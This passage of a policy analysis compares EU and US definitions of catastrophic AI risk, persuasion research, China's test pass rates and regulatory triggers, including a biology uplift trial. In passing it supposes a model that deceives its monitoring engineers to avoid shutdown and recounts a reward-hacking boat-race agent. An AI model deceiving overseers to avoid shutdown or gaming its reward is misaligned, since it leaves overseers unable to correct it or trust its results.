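The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" far more broadly in Article 3(65). The European Commission's *Article 3* limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and pass it on to users.

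The definition has no minimum number of deaths, no minimum cost and no closed list of mechanisms. Its main limit is that the harm must be linked to high-impact capabilities, which should exclude harm that an old, weak model could cause just as easily. But Article 3(64) defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so the most advanced model always qualifies, even if it is harmless.

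*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. European lawmakers chose this breadth openly, and judges can at least look up fundamental rights in the EU's charter. The EU's wording also covers dangers that a casualty count misses, such as large-scale manipulation, which CSIS lists among the EU's added risks. But the wording is easier to defend as a reason to make companies study a risk than as grounds for taking a model off the market, because almost every political dispute is about the good of "society as a whole".

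### Four invented incidents

The differences are easier to see in examples. Each of these incidents involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

- **Cyberattack:** A gang chooses a payments company as its target and leaves a model to attack it. The model works alone for nine days and destroys records that cost $1.4 billion to restore.
- **Bank run:** A trader has a model write hundreds of posts falsely claiming that a sound bank is insolvent. Customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Shareholders lose $2 billion and uninsured depositors lose $300 million.
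- **Protest:** Campaigners use a model to plan lawful marches and write leaflets. The marches close a shopping district for a week, and businesses lose $1.2 billion in sales.
- **Election story:** A user has a model write a false report that a candidate has withdrawn. Some of the candidate's supporters stay at home, and the candidate narrowly loses.

The laws define risks, so the table shows whether a foreseeable and material risk of each incident would count.

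| Element | Cyberattack | Bank run | Protest | Election story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US:** harm above the floor | Yes, if the records are property | No; without the shareholders' losses, only $300 million remains | Probably not; lost sales are not clearly property | No deaths, injuries or property damage |
| **US:** single incident | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| **US:** material contribution | Yes | Doubtful; the trader could have written the posts | Doubtful | Doubtful |
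| **US:** mechanism in SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, a cyberattack without meaningful oversight | None | None | None |
| **US:** mechanism in the FRONTIER Act | Yes, and perhaps also a cyber weapon | None | None | None |
| **US:** exclusions | None applies | Equity losses | None needed | None needed |
| **US result** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **EU:** market reach or protected interest | Public security | Society as a whole | Public security, on a hostile reading | Fundamental rights |
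| **EU:** specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably | Doubtful | Very doubtful | Doubtful |
| **EU:** can spread at scale across the value chain | Probably | Possibly | Doubtful | Possibly |
| **EU result** | Probably covered | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable |

Coverage of the cyberattack is less certain than the table suggests. If a gang member had directed each step, SB 53 might not cover it, and coverage under the FRONTIER Act would depend on the meaning of "cyber weapon".

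If uninsured depositors had lost $1.3 billion in the bank run, the harm would have passed the floor, but spreading rumours would still not be a listed mechanism. If the model had also acted alone and profited by betting against the bank's shares, an official might call that theft by false pretense. The argument is weak because the depositors did not hand their money to the model, but a court would have to decide. Under SB 1047, an official could have used the catch-all instead of making this argument.

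To use the US wording against the protest or the election story, an official would have to misread both the harm floor and the list of mechanisms. Both barriers are worth keeping because a later amendment or a sympathetic judge might remove one. Under the EU wording, the result for the election story depends mostly on whether the risk is specific to advanced models. Much weaker models can write one false story, but a regulator could point to a leading model's ability to write a different one for every voter.

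### Harm that builds up slowly

The floor and the single-incident rule also exclude some very serious harm. Suppose a popular model gives slightly wrong advice about drug doses, and 2,000 people die over three years, one at a time. Or suppose criminals use a model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each, $2 billion in total. Neither would normally count as a single incident, and the drug advice would not be a listed mechanism either. It seems arbitrary for a law to cover 51 deaths in an afternoon but not 2,000 over three years.

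People might also lose control of AI gradually. If companies and government agencies handed one important decision after another to AI, they might become unable to take those decisions back, even though no incident had ever occurred.

The usual reply is that other laws can deal with spread-out harm. Product liability covers some kinds of bad advice, and the police can prosecute fraud. Slow harm also gives legislators time to collect evidence and write a suitable rule, whereas a blocking power is for disasters that nobody can undo. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties under other laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws and regulating how people and businesses use AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. States could still protect children from AI systems.

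This reply is fairly convincing for fraud and medical errors, but the FRONTIER Act protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on how developers develop, train, evaluate or release a model. If the bad drug advice came from a fault in training, the developer might be the only one able to fix it. States might still be able to act, because the bill's actual ban on state laws is narrower, covering transparency, audits and incident reporting connected with catastrophic risk. Congress should make this clear. The reply is much weaker for a gradual loss of control, because it is hard to name an existing law that would deal with it.

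Removing the single-incident rule from a blocking power would be a mistake, because an official could then add together enough scattered losses over three years to make a case against almost any widely used model. A lower threshold for reporting than for blocking would be better. The EU's separate definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of one person, and an American act could require developers to report patterns of deaths and injuries without letting anyone suspend a model on that basis alone. SB 53 already varies its definition by purpose, since its whistleblower protections cover catastrophic risks from foundation models of any size.

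### Benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act contains a second standard that could bring content back into the assessment. The largest developers must reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed evaluators would apply this test, considering the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

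There is a reasonable case for weighing benefits, because every powerful technology carries some risk and a rule that allowed none would ban useful models. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in defence of SB 1047, which required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that also balances costs and benefits. But courts have applied reasonable care to many kinds of accidents for generations, and the bill's formula has no such history.

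The bill limits which risks count but not which benefits. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $500 million. An evaluator credits the first with $800 million in benefits but the second with only $400 million, because it considers the second model's political answers "divisive". The first model passes and the second fails, although they are equally dangerous and nobody has claimed that political speech is a catastrophic risk. Because the Under Secretary licenses the evaluators and can require further assessments, evaluators would have reason to learn which benefits the government values.

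The standard could also be too lenient. A model that brought $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, since the expected loss would be $50 billion. The model could pass even if a $10 million fix would remove most of the danger, because the test compares total benefits with total risk and leaves out whether more protection would be worth its cost.

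The Secretary, by contrast, does not have to weigh benefits before using the emergency power, and could suspend a model without considering the people who rely on it for medical or legal information.

Congress could fix the standard by having evaluators judge whether the developer has taken every precaution whose cost is reasonable for how much it would reduce the listed risks. Evaluators would then have no reason to value a model's conversations. If Congress prefers that evaluators still weigh benefits, it could add a sentence such as "No person may reduce a model's anticipated benefits because of the viewpoint, subject or political effect of its lawful output."

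## Deciding what to do about persuasion, bias and misinformation

The American definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only because it changes people's minds. The EU and some AI companies do count manipulation as a severe risk, and this is the easiest way for a safety threshold to extend to political content. An official who can restrict a model for being too persuasive has to decide which of its arguments are harmful. Bias and misinformation raise the same problem, because people often disagree about them along party lines.

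### How regulators and companies have chosen

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because persuasion is listed separately from deception, a model that made honest arguments to millions of people could meet the definition if somebody judged the result to be a "distortion". CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*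 reports that the companies that signed the Code have been discussing how to identify such cases.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, dropping persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Its first safety framework, published in December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy. A model at the highest persuasion level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not specify which criteria they fail. It now deals with them by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning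 and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

Some critics thought this was a mistake. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found only one technical reason for the change, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepted the logic of leaving out harms that can be fixed after they begin, but argued that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo by the time anyone noticed it.

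Harmful manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents because of regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU Code and California's law, defines the risk to include election interference and campaigns "to manipulate public opinion". But the company calls its approach exploratory and has not set capability levels for manipulation, though it has for weapons and cyberattack. It thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

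Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so add to expected harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory. It argues against costly security measures for such models because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI seems to have left persuasion out partly for similar reasons.

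Google can decide what counts as "high stakes contexts" because its framework governs only its own products. If a statute used the same words, an official would decide, and would probably include elections among the first.

### What experiments can measure

The largest experiment on AI persuasion tested arguments from both left and right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, drawn from a balanced set of 707, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to increase it, then rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

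The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made it persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent facts, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

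These results suggest that a compute threshold is a poor way to identify persuasive models. Ten times as much training computation raised persuasive effect by about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of later training. The researchers also had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. Llama's training took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that frontier laws use as a threshold, so those laws would not cover it.

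Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The table shows the results on political opinions.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
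| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, did not catch up even after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants could barely tell which claims were false. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to AI gave about 15p more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

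The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations. By then, the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were volunteers in an online survey, and the researchers acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

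### Whether persuasion can have a neutral threshold

A legislature could use this method to write a viewpoint-neutral threshold. For example, the law could apply to any model that moves average opinion by more than 20 points on a balanced set of issues. But none of these results supports calling such a model a catastrophic risk.

Nobody has shown that a shift on an opinion scale leads to mass deaths or destruction. Suppose a model talks to a million voters and 1.9% of them vote differently ten months later. That rate is probably too high, since moving one point on an agreement scale is a much smaller change than switching a vote. Even at that rate, only 19,000 votes would change. That could decide a close election, which would matter a great deal, but campaigns also exist to change votes, and the official judging whether the persuasion was harmful might owe their job to the result.

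The score also measures only how much a model changes people's views, so a model that talks people out of a conspiracy theory could score as highly as one that talks them into it. Because AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, a developer could get under the limit by making its model less informative.

Google DeepMind has tried to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes rational persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and manipulation as exploiting their emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The company ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, measuring how often models used manipulative tactics and whether they succeeded. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so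 a single score would be misleading.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers studies in finance, health and public policy. Harm is fairly easy to identify in finance, since most people agree that it is bad to be tricked out of money. In public policy, a tester has to decide which political choice counts as harmful. The tester could instead count only tactics, such as appeals to fear, but politicians of every party use those.

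Another kind of test measures whether a model will agree to persuade someone at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Few people would object to the topics in this study, but the result depends on which topics are chosen, and a government could run the same kind of test with questions about its own record.

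### China's pass rates

China requires developers to run tests of this kind. In February 2024 a government standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimum requirements:

- The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
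- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. Some of these are about China's political system, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

These rules use numbers, let developers check compliance before release, and penalise needless refusals, all of which a drafter might want in a safety threshold. But the first group of risks they cover is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state or damaging the country's image. The pass rates set how consistently a model must follow the official line but don't limit what that line is. A numerical threshold protects speech only if it measures something other than the content of opinions.

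The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, rated how well six jurisdictions protect expression in generative AI (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025). The United States scored 93.8% and China 12%. The EU came second, but the think tank criticised its "systemic risk" provisions as poorly defined. It also put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, and the one from the Chinese company Alibaba systematically refused to answer. The percentages depend on the think tank's own scoring. A company may restrict its model for other reasons, but Alibaba's refusals are what one would expect under China's rules.

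### Rules about what the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma". A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

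A rule about which models the government buys is much less dangerous than a ban. The government has to choose some model for its staff, and it can reasonably care whether the answers are accurate. A company that refuses the terms can still sell its model to everyone else. Trump's order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

But the difference shrinks when the government is a large customer. Maintaining a separate model for one buyer is expensive, so a developer may change the version everyone uses. The Supreme Court has limited the government's power to punish contractors for their political speech, but a company that wants the next contract may change its model without being threatened.

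The order also shows why "bias" would be a poor trigger for a power to block models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. Less than two years later, Trump's order treated some attempts to make models more inclusive as bias. If a law had let officials suspend "biased" models, the two administrations could have used it against opposite kinds of model.

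The libertarian Cato Institute made a related criticism while Biden was president, arguing that government rules on misinformation and hate speech would suppress lawful opinions, and that official pressure could have a similar effect without any formal rule. The same argument applies to Trump's order. But Cato accepted that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons, so even a strong critic of AI regulation distinguishes those dangers from offensive or mistaken opinions.

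Cato also expects competition to protect users, because anyone who dislikes one chatbot can easily switch to another. This is true as long as there are many good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that the companies with the most persuasive models could gain political influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. That is a serious concern, but a power to block models would transfer some of that influence to the government.

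### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

Statutory limits may be needed even with the First Amendment, because lawyers disagree about whether it fully protects what a model writes. The law professor Peter Salib argues that it does not, because no person with free speech rights is communicating. In his view, an AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer designed it to write about almost anything, so its answers don't convey a particular message from the developer. The answers aren't the user's speech either, since people ask questions to learn something they don't know. A company's speech rights come from the people behind it, so it can't claim a right that none of them has.

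Salib still thinks the First Amendment gives these answers some protection, because people have an interest in reading them and use them to produce their own speech. The government would need a legitimate reason to restrict them, but the restrictions would not have to pass the strictest constitutional tests. He worries that courts applying those tests would strike down good safety laws, which have to restrict dangerous outputs directly.

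Other scholars disagree about whose speech a model's outputs are. Salib cites Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who attribute them to the model's programmers, and Cass Sunstein, who attributes them to its users. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the outputs are often the creators' speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects what people use a model to write, just as it protects their use of other tools. They still expect courts to allow a licensing system for models if it has the right procedures.

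The strongest reply to Salib is that developers have more control over their models than he suggests. He compares training a model to teaching values to an unruly child. But OpenAI publishes detailed rules for how its models should behave, including on political subjects, which makes the company look more like an editor with a house style. Trump's order also assumes that developers can build their own ideological judgments into a model. If they can, at least some of the model's answers seem to express the developer's views.

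Readers' rights may also be stronger than Salib's test implies. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the American readers' First Amendment rights, even though the foreign authors had none. The Court has not decided how this applies to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

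Whether the Constitution protects a model's answers matters less for weapons than for politics. Even if the answers are fully protected, the government has a strong case for restricting working instructions for a nerve agent. Salib expects rules against deadly outputs to survive a constitutional challenge most easily, and rules against bigoted outputs least easily. If he is right that the Constitution protects a model's answers less than human speech, an AI act should make up for this by giving developers and users a right to challenge an order based on lawful political content, whether or not a court would call that content speech.

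### Three ways to write the law

A legislature could exclude persuasion, bias and misinformation from its threshold. Officials would then have to base every order on a danger such as a weapon or a cyberattack, and could not use the act to judge political arguments. Fraud, discrimination and election laws would still apply. The main objection is that a model might one day become persuasive enough to cause a disaster. Part of that danger already falls under loss of control. If a model deceived the engineers who monitor it to avoid being shut down, the act could treat this as evading control, without a general rule on persuasion.

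A narrower category could cover large-scale deception about who is speaking. If a model runs 50,000 social media accounts that pretend to be local voters, a law could prohibit the pretence whichever candidate they support. The law should not extend to false content, because officials would then have to decide what is true. It would also need to leave room for anonymous political writing, which the Supreme Court has protected. Closing the accounts and punishing the person responsible makes more sense than suspending the model, which could be helping millions of other people with ordinary work at the time.

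The case for a broad category is that some of the worst political harm causes no immediate deaths. A party or company with exclusive use of the most persuasive model might win election after election, and voters might never realise why. Mowshowitz argues that it could be too late to act by the time the harm was obvious. But a government that wanted to entrench itself could use a broad blocking power to remove models that helped its opponents. The broad category suits research, like Google DeepMind's nine studies, better than it suits deciding whether people may use a model.

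The best choice is to exclude persuasion, bias and misinformation from the blocking power and deal with covert deception in a separate law. Universities and developers can keep studying persuasion, but the government's testing office should not grade models on it, because a political use would then be easy to add, as face recognition is in Volokh's example. The act's exclusion clause could read: "No official may restrict a model because its lawful output persuades people, or because that output is false, biased or offensive."

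Better evidence could justify adding a persuasive ability to the list. Researchers might find that a model could get most people to do something plainly against their own interests, such as giving their savings to a stranger. If the result held across many subjects and outside paid surveys, the ability would come close to the highest persuasion level in OpenAI's original framework. Testers could measure it without deciding which political opinions are harmful, and a legislature could then vote on whether to add it.

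## Choosing and measuring the trigger

Once a legislature has listed the dangers, it needs a trigger, the measurable fact that brings a model or developer under the law. Most triggers, such as training computation or revenue, are proxies for danger. A company can arrange its business to stay under the threshold, and an official can change how the government measures it. Changes in technology can also make a threshold a poor guide to danger, even if everyone behaves honestly.

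### Four triggers compared

For any threshold, Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking how early a developer can know the value, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A drafter worried about political control should also ask who could manipulate it.

| Trigger | What it measures | How a company could bend it | How an official could bend it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
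| Training compute | Effort spent on training | Stop just short of the limit, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Change which computation counts | Quickly, as training gets cheaper and more efficient |
| Tested capability | What the model can help people do | Test it half-heartedly | Choose easy tasks or a weak comparison group | More slowly, if testers keep the tasks realistic |
| Developer size | Money | Move revenue or research to another company | Set the figure to catch one company and spare its rival | Inflation and growth bring in more companies |
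| Combination | Several of these | Stay under any limit that the law requires | Bend whichever part is loosest | As fast as its weakest required part |

Training compute is the hardest of these triggers to use against speech, because a model's political answers don't affect it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10^26, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in American bills to that order. But developers increasingly improve a model's answers by giving it more computation when people use it, which a training threshold misses. This is one reason Bommasani and colleagues advise using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

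A capability test measures something much closer to the harm, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and experts may disagree about which tests to trust. Who does the testing also matters. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which led to widespread non-compliance.

A trigger based on developer size is easy to audit and spares small firms paperwork, but a small firm can build a dangerous model. Size is also more open to political abuse than it looks, because so few companies train frontier models that a revenue threshold can target particular companies almost as precisely as naming them.

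In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) to cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that only a small number of companies would qualify.

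A company can avoid a law by failing any one of the conditions joined by "and", whereas officials can apply the law if the company meets any one of those joined by "or". Anthropic's proposal would cover a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and spent $2 billion a year on research. The FRONTIER Act would not, because every tier of that bill starts at 10^26 operations. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $300 million a year and spent $800 million on research would fall under the bill's lowest tier but outside Anthropic's proposal, however dangerous its model was.

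It would be better to use each trigger for a separate purpose. Compute would determine which models a developer must test, and the test results would determine whether anyone may restrict a model. The developer's size would affect only the amount of paperwork. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

The compute filter would still miss some dangerous models. The EU has a scientific panel that can alert the regulator to such models, and an American act could copy this, provided that an alert leads only to a test. The act should not copy the EU rule that lets the regulator consider how many people use a model, including whether it has 10,000 registered business users. Popularity does not make a model better at designing a virus, and an official who disliked a chatbot's answers could use its popularity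 as a reason to regulate it.

### When a proxy stops tracking its target

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't work. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI's researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would collect them by finishing the race. It got a higher score by circling endlessly to hit the same bonuses rather than finishing. A legal proxy can fail in a similar way. It may be underinclusive, missing things the legislature wanted to cover, or overinclusive, covering things it wanted to leave alone.

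The closest historical case is the American export controls on supercomputers. The government restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the limit was 195. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, ordinary computers kept catching up, and the government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 limit. By then buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work, but the government kept using MTOPS until 2006.

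A training compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross 10^26 operations with models that are no longer unusual, while better training methods will give models below the threshold dangerous abilities. These changes can be fast. According to the article, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

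Overinclusiveness is the fault that helps a political abuser. If 300 harmless models cross the threshold, the testing office can't examine them all and has to choose which ones to test. The article describes a similar problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which on a literal reading made it a crime to share a password or use social media at work. A federal appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

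The article recommends frequent reviews, fast updating and a purpose clause that courts should use to interpret the rule. Such a clause is helpful for a duty to test or report, but if the act includes a blocking power, courts should be able to use the clause only to narrow the trigger.

### How a capability test becomes a legal trigger

Suppose a bill covers any model that gives novices "substantial help" with biological weapons. Before anyone can apply those words, somebody has to settle six things:

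- **Threat model:** who might cause the harm, and by what steps.
- **Task:** something safe that testers can watch people do in place of the real thing.
- **Comparison group:** similar people who attempt the task without the model.
- **Uplift:** the difference the model makes, as a ratio or in percentage points.
- **Margin of error:** how far chance could have moved the result.
- **Decision rule:** what result triggers the duty, and who benefits from the doubt.

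If the act leaves these open, whoever fills them in has most of the power to decide which models it covers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The threat model was a person with little laboratory experience who tries to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without an instructor or written protocol and attempted harmless versions of the steps, such as growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease.

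Seventy-seven randomly chosen people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, so people with AI did slightly worse.

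With only nine successes in total, chance could easily have produced that difference. A standard way to measure the uncertainty is to take the logarithm of the ratio and calculate its standard error from the counts:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The logarithm of 0.79 is about −0.24. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small counts and get 0.24 to 2.62. On either calculation, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

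Now suppose that the law covers a model if it "at least doubles success". Officials could read those words in three ways:

- If the best estimate must be 2 or more, the models are not covered, because the estimate is 0.79.
- If the evidence must show a doubling, so that the whole interval lies above 2, they are not covered either.
- If the law applies unless the evidence rules out a doubling, they are covered, because the interval extends past 2.

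So the same trial of the same models can support opposite decisions, and small trials make this worse. Under the second reading, a developer would have a reason to run a trial too small to show anything. A hostile official could do the same under the third, because a tiny trial never rules anything out. The act should therefore require a minimum precision as well as a threshold. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than the experts they consulted had expected.

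The separate tasks show another problem with the rule.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core steps | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Not ruled out |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | Ruled out |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | Ruled out |
| Producing virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Not ruled out |
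| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | Not ruled out |

More than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, so no model could have doubled their success rate, even if everyone using it had succeeded. Conversely, a model could double a one-in-a-million chance without making much difference to safety. Measuring the change in percentage points avoids both problems. For the three core steps, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The trial can't rule out a doubling, but at the same level of confidence it rules out a rise of 10 points. A drafter could require both a doubling and a minimum rise in points on the complete sequence, although even a small rise could matter if very many people were trying.

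Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A rough calculation from those figures puts the chance that AI at least doubled the likelihood of success at about 13%. A law could define its trigger as a probability like this, which is easier to debate openly than "substantial help". But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. A legal test should fix the main analysis in advance, because a tester who can choose it afterwards can often find one that gives the answer they want.

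A test's criteria sometimes have to change after it begins. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because they had been unable to give participants enough material. They made the change before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, and they disclosed it. A regulator could require the same of any changes to its own tests.

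### What the trial cannot settle

The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Much stronger models have since replaced those, and the trial did not test what a trained biologist could do with one. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real attack harder than the trial suggests. But 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a more skilled user might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

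Trials of this kind are also slow. The laboratory work took eight weeks, during which OpenAI released GPT-5, and the paper appeared about six months later. Legislatures are unlikely to make every release wait for a new trial, so regulators will mostly rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a model can answer in hours. But the models in the trial gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, even though they came from companies whose systems were already beating experts on biology benchmarks. A law based on those benchmarks could have covered models that this trial did not show to be dangerous. Regulators could use benchmarks to decide which models need closer study, and run occasional trials to check that the scores still correspond to what people can do.

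Choosing a comparison group will become harder as people get used to working with AI. Suppose a regulator compares each new model with the one before it, and five models in a row each raise the success rate by 30%. No single model doubles the rate, but together they raise it to 3.7 times its original level. A developer would like this moving baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would catch the gradual rise, but it would eventually put every new model over the threshold, including those that add nothing to what people can already download. The act could require testers to report how each model compares with both the fixed baseline and the tools currently available. The first comparison would be used to decide whether the model needs safeguards, and the second to decide whether blocking it would do any good.

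### How few company thresholds have numbers

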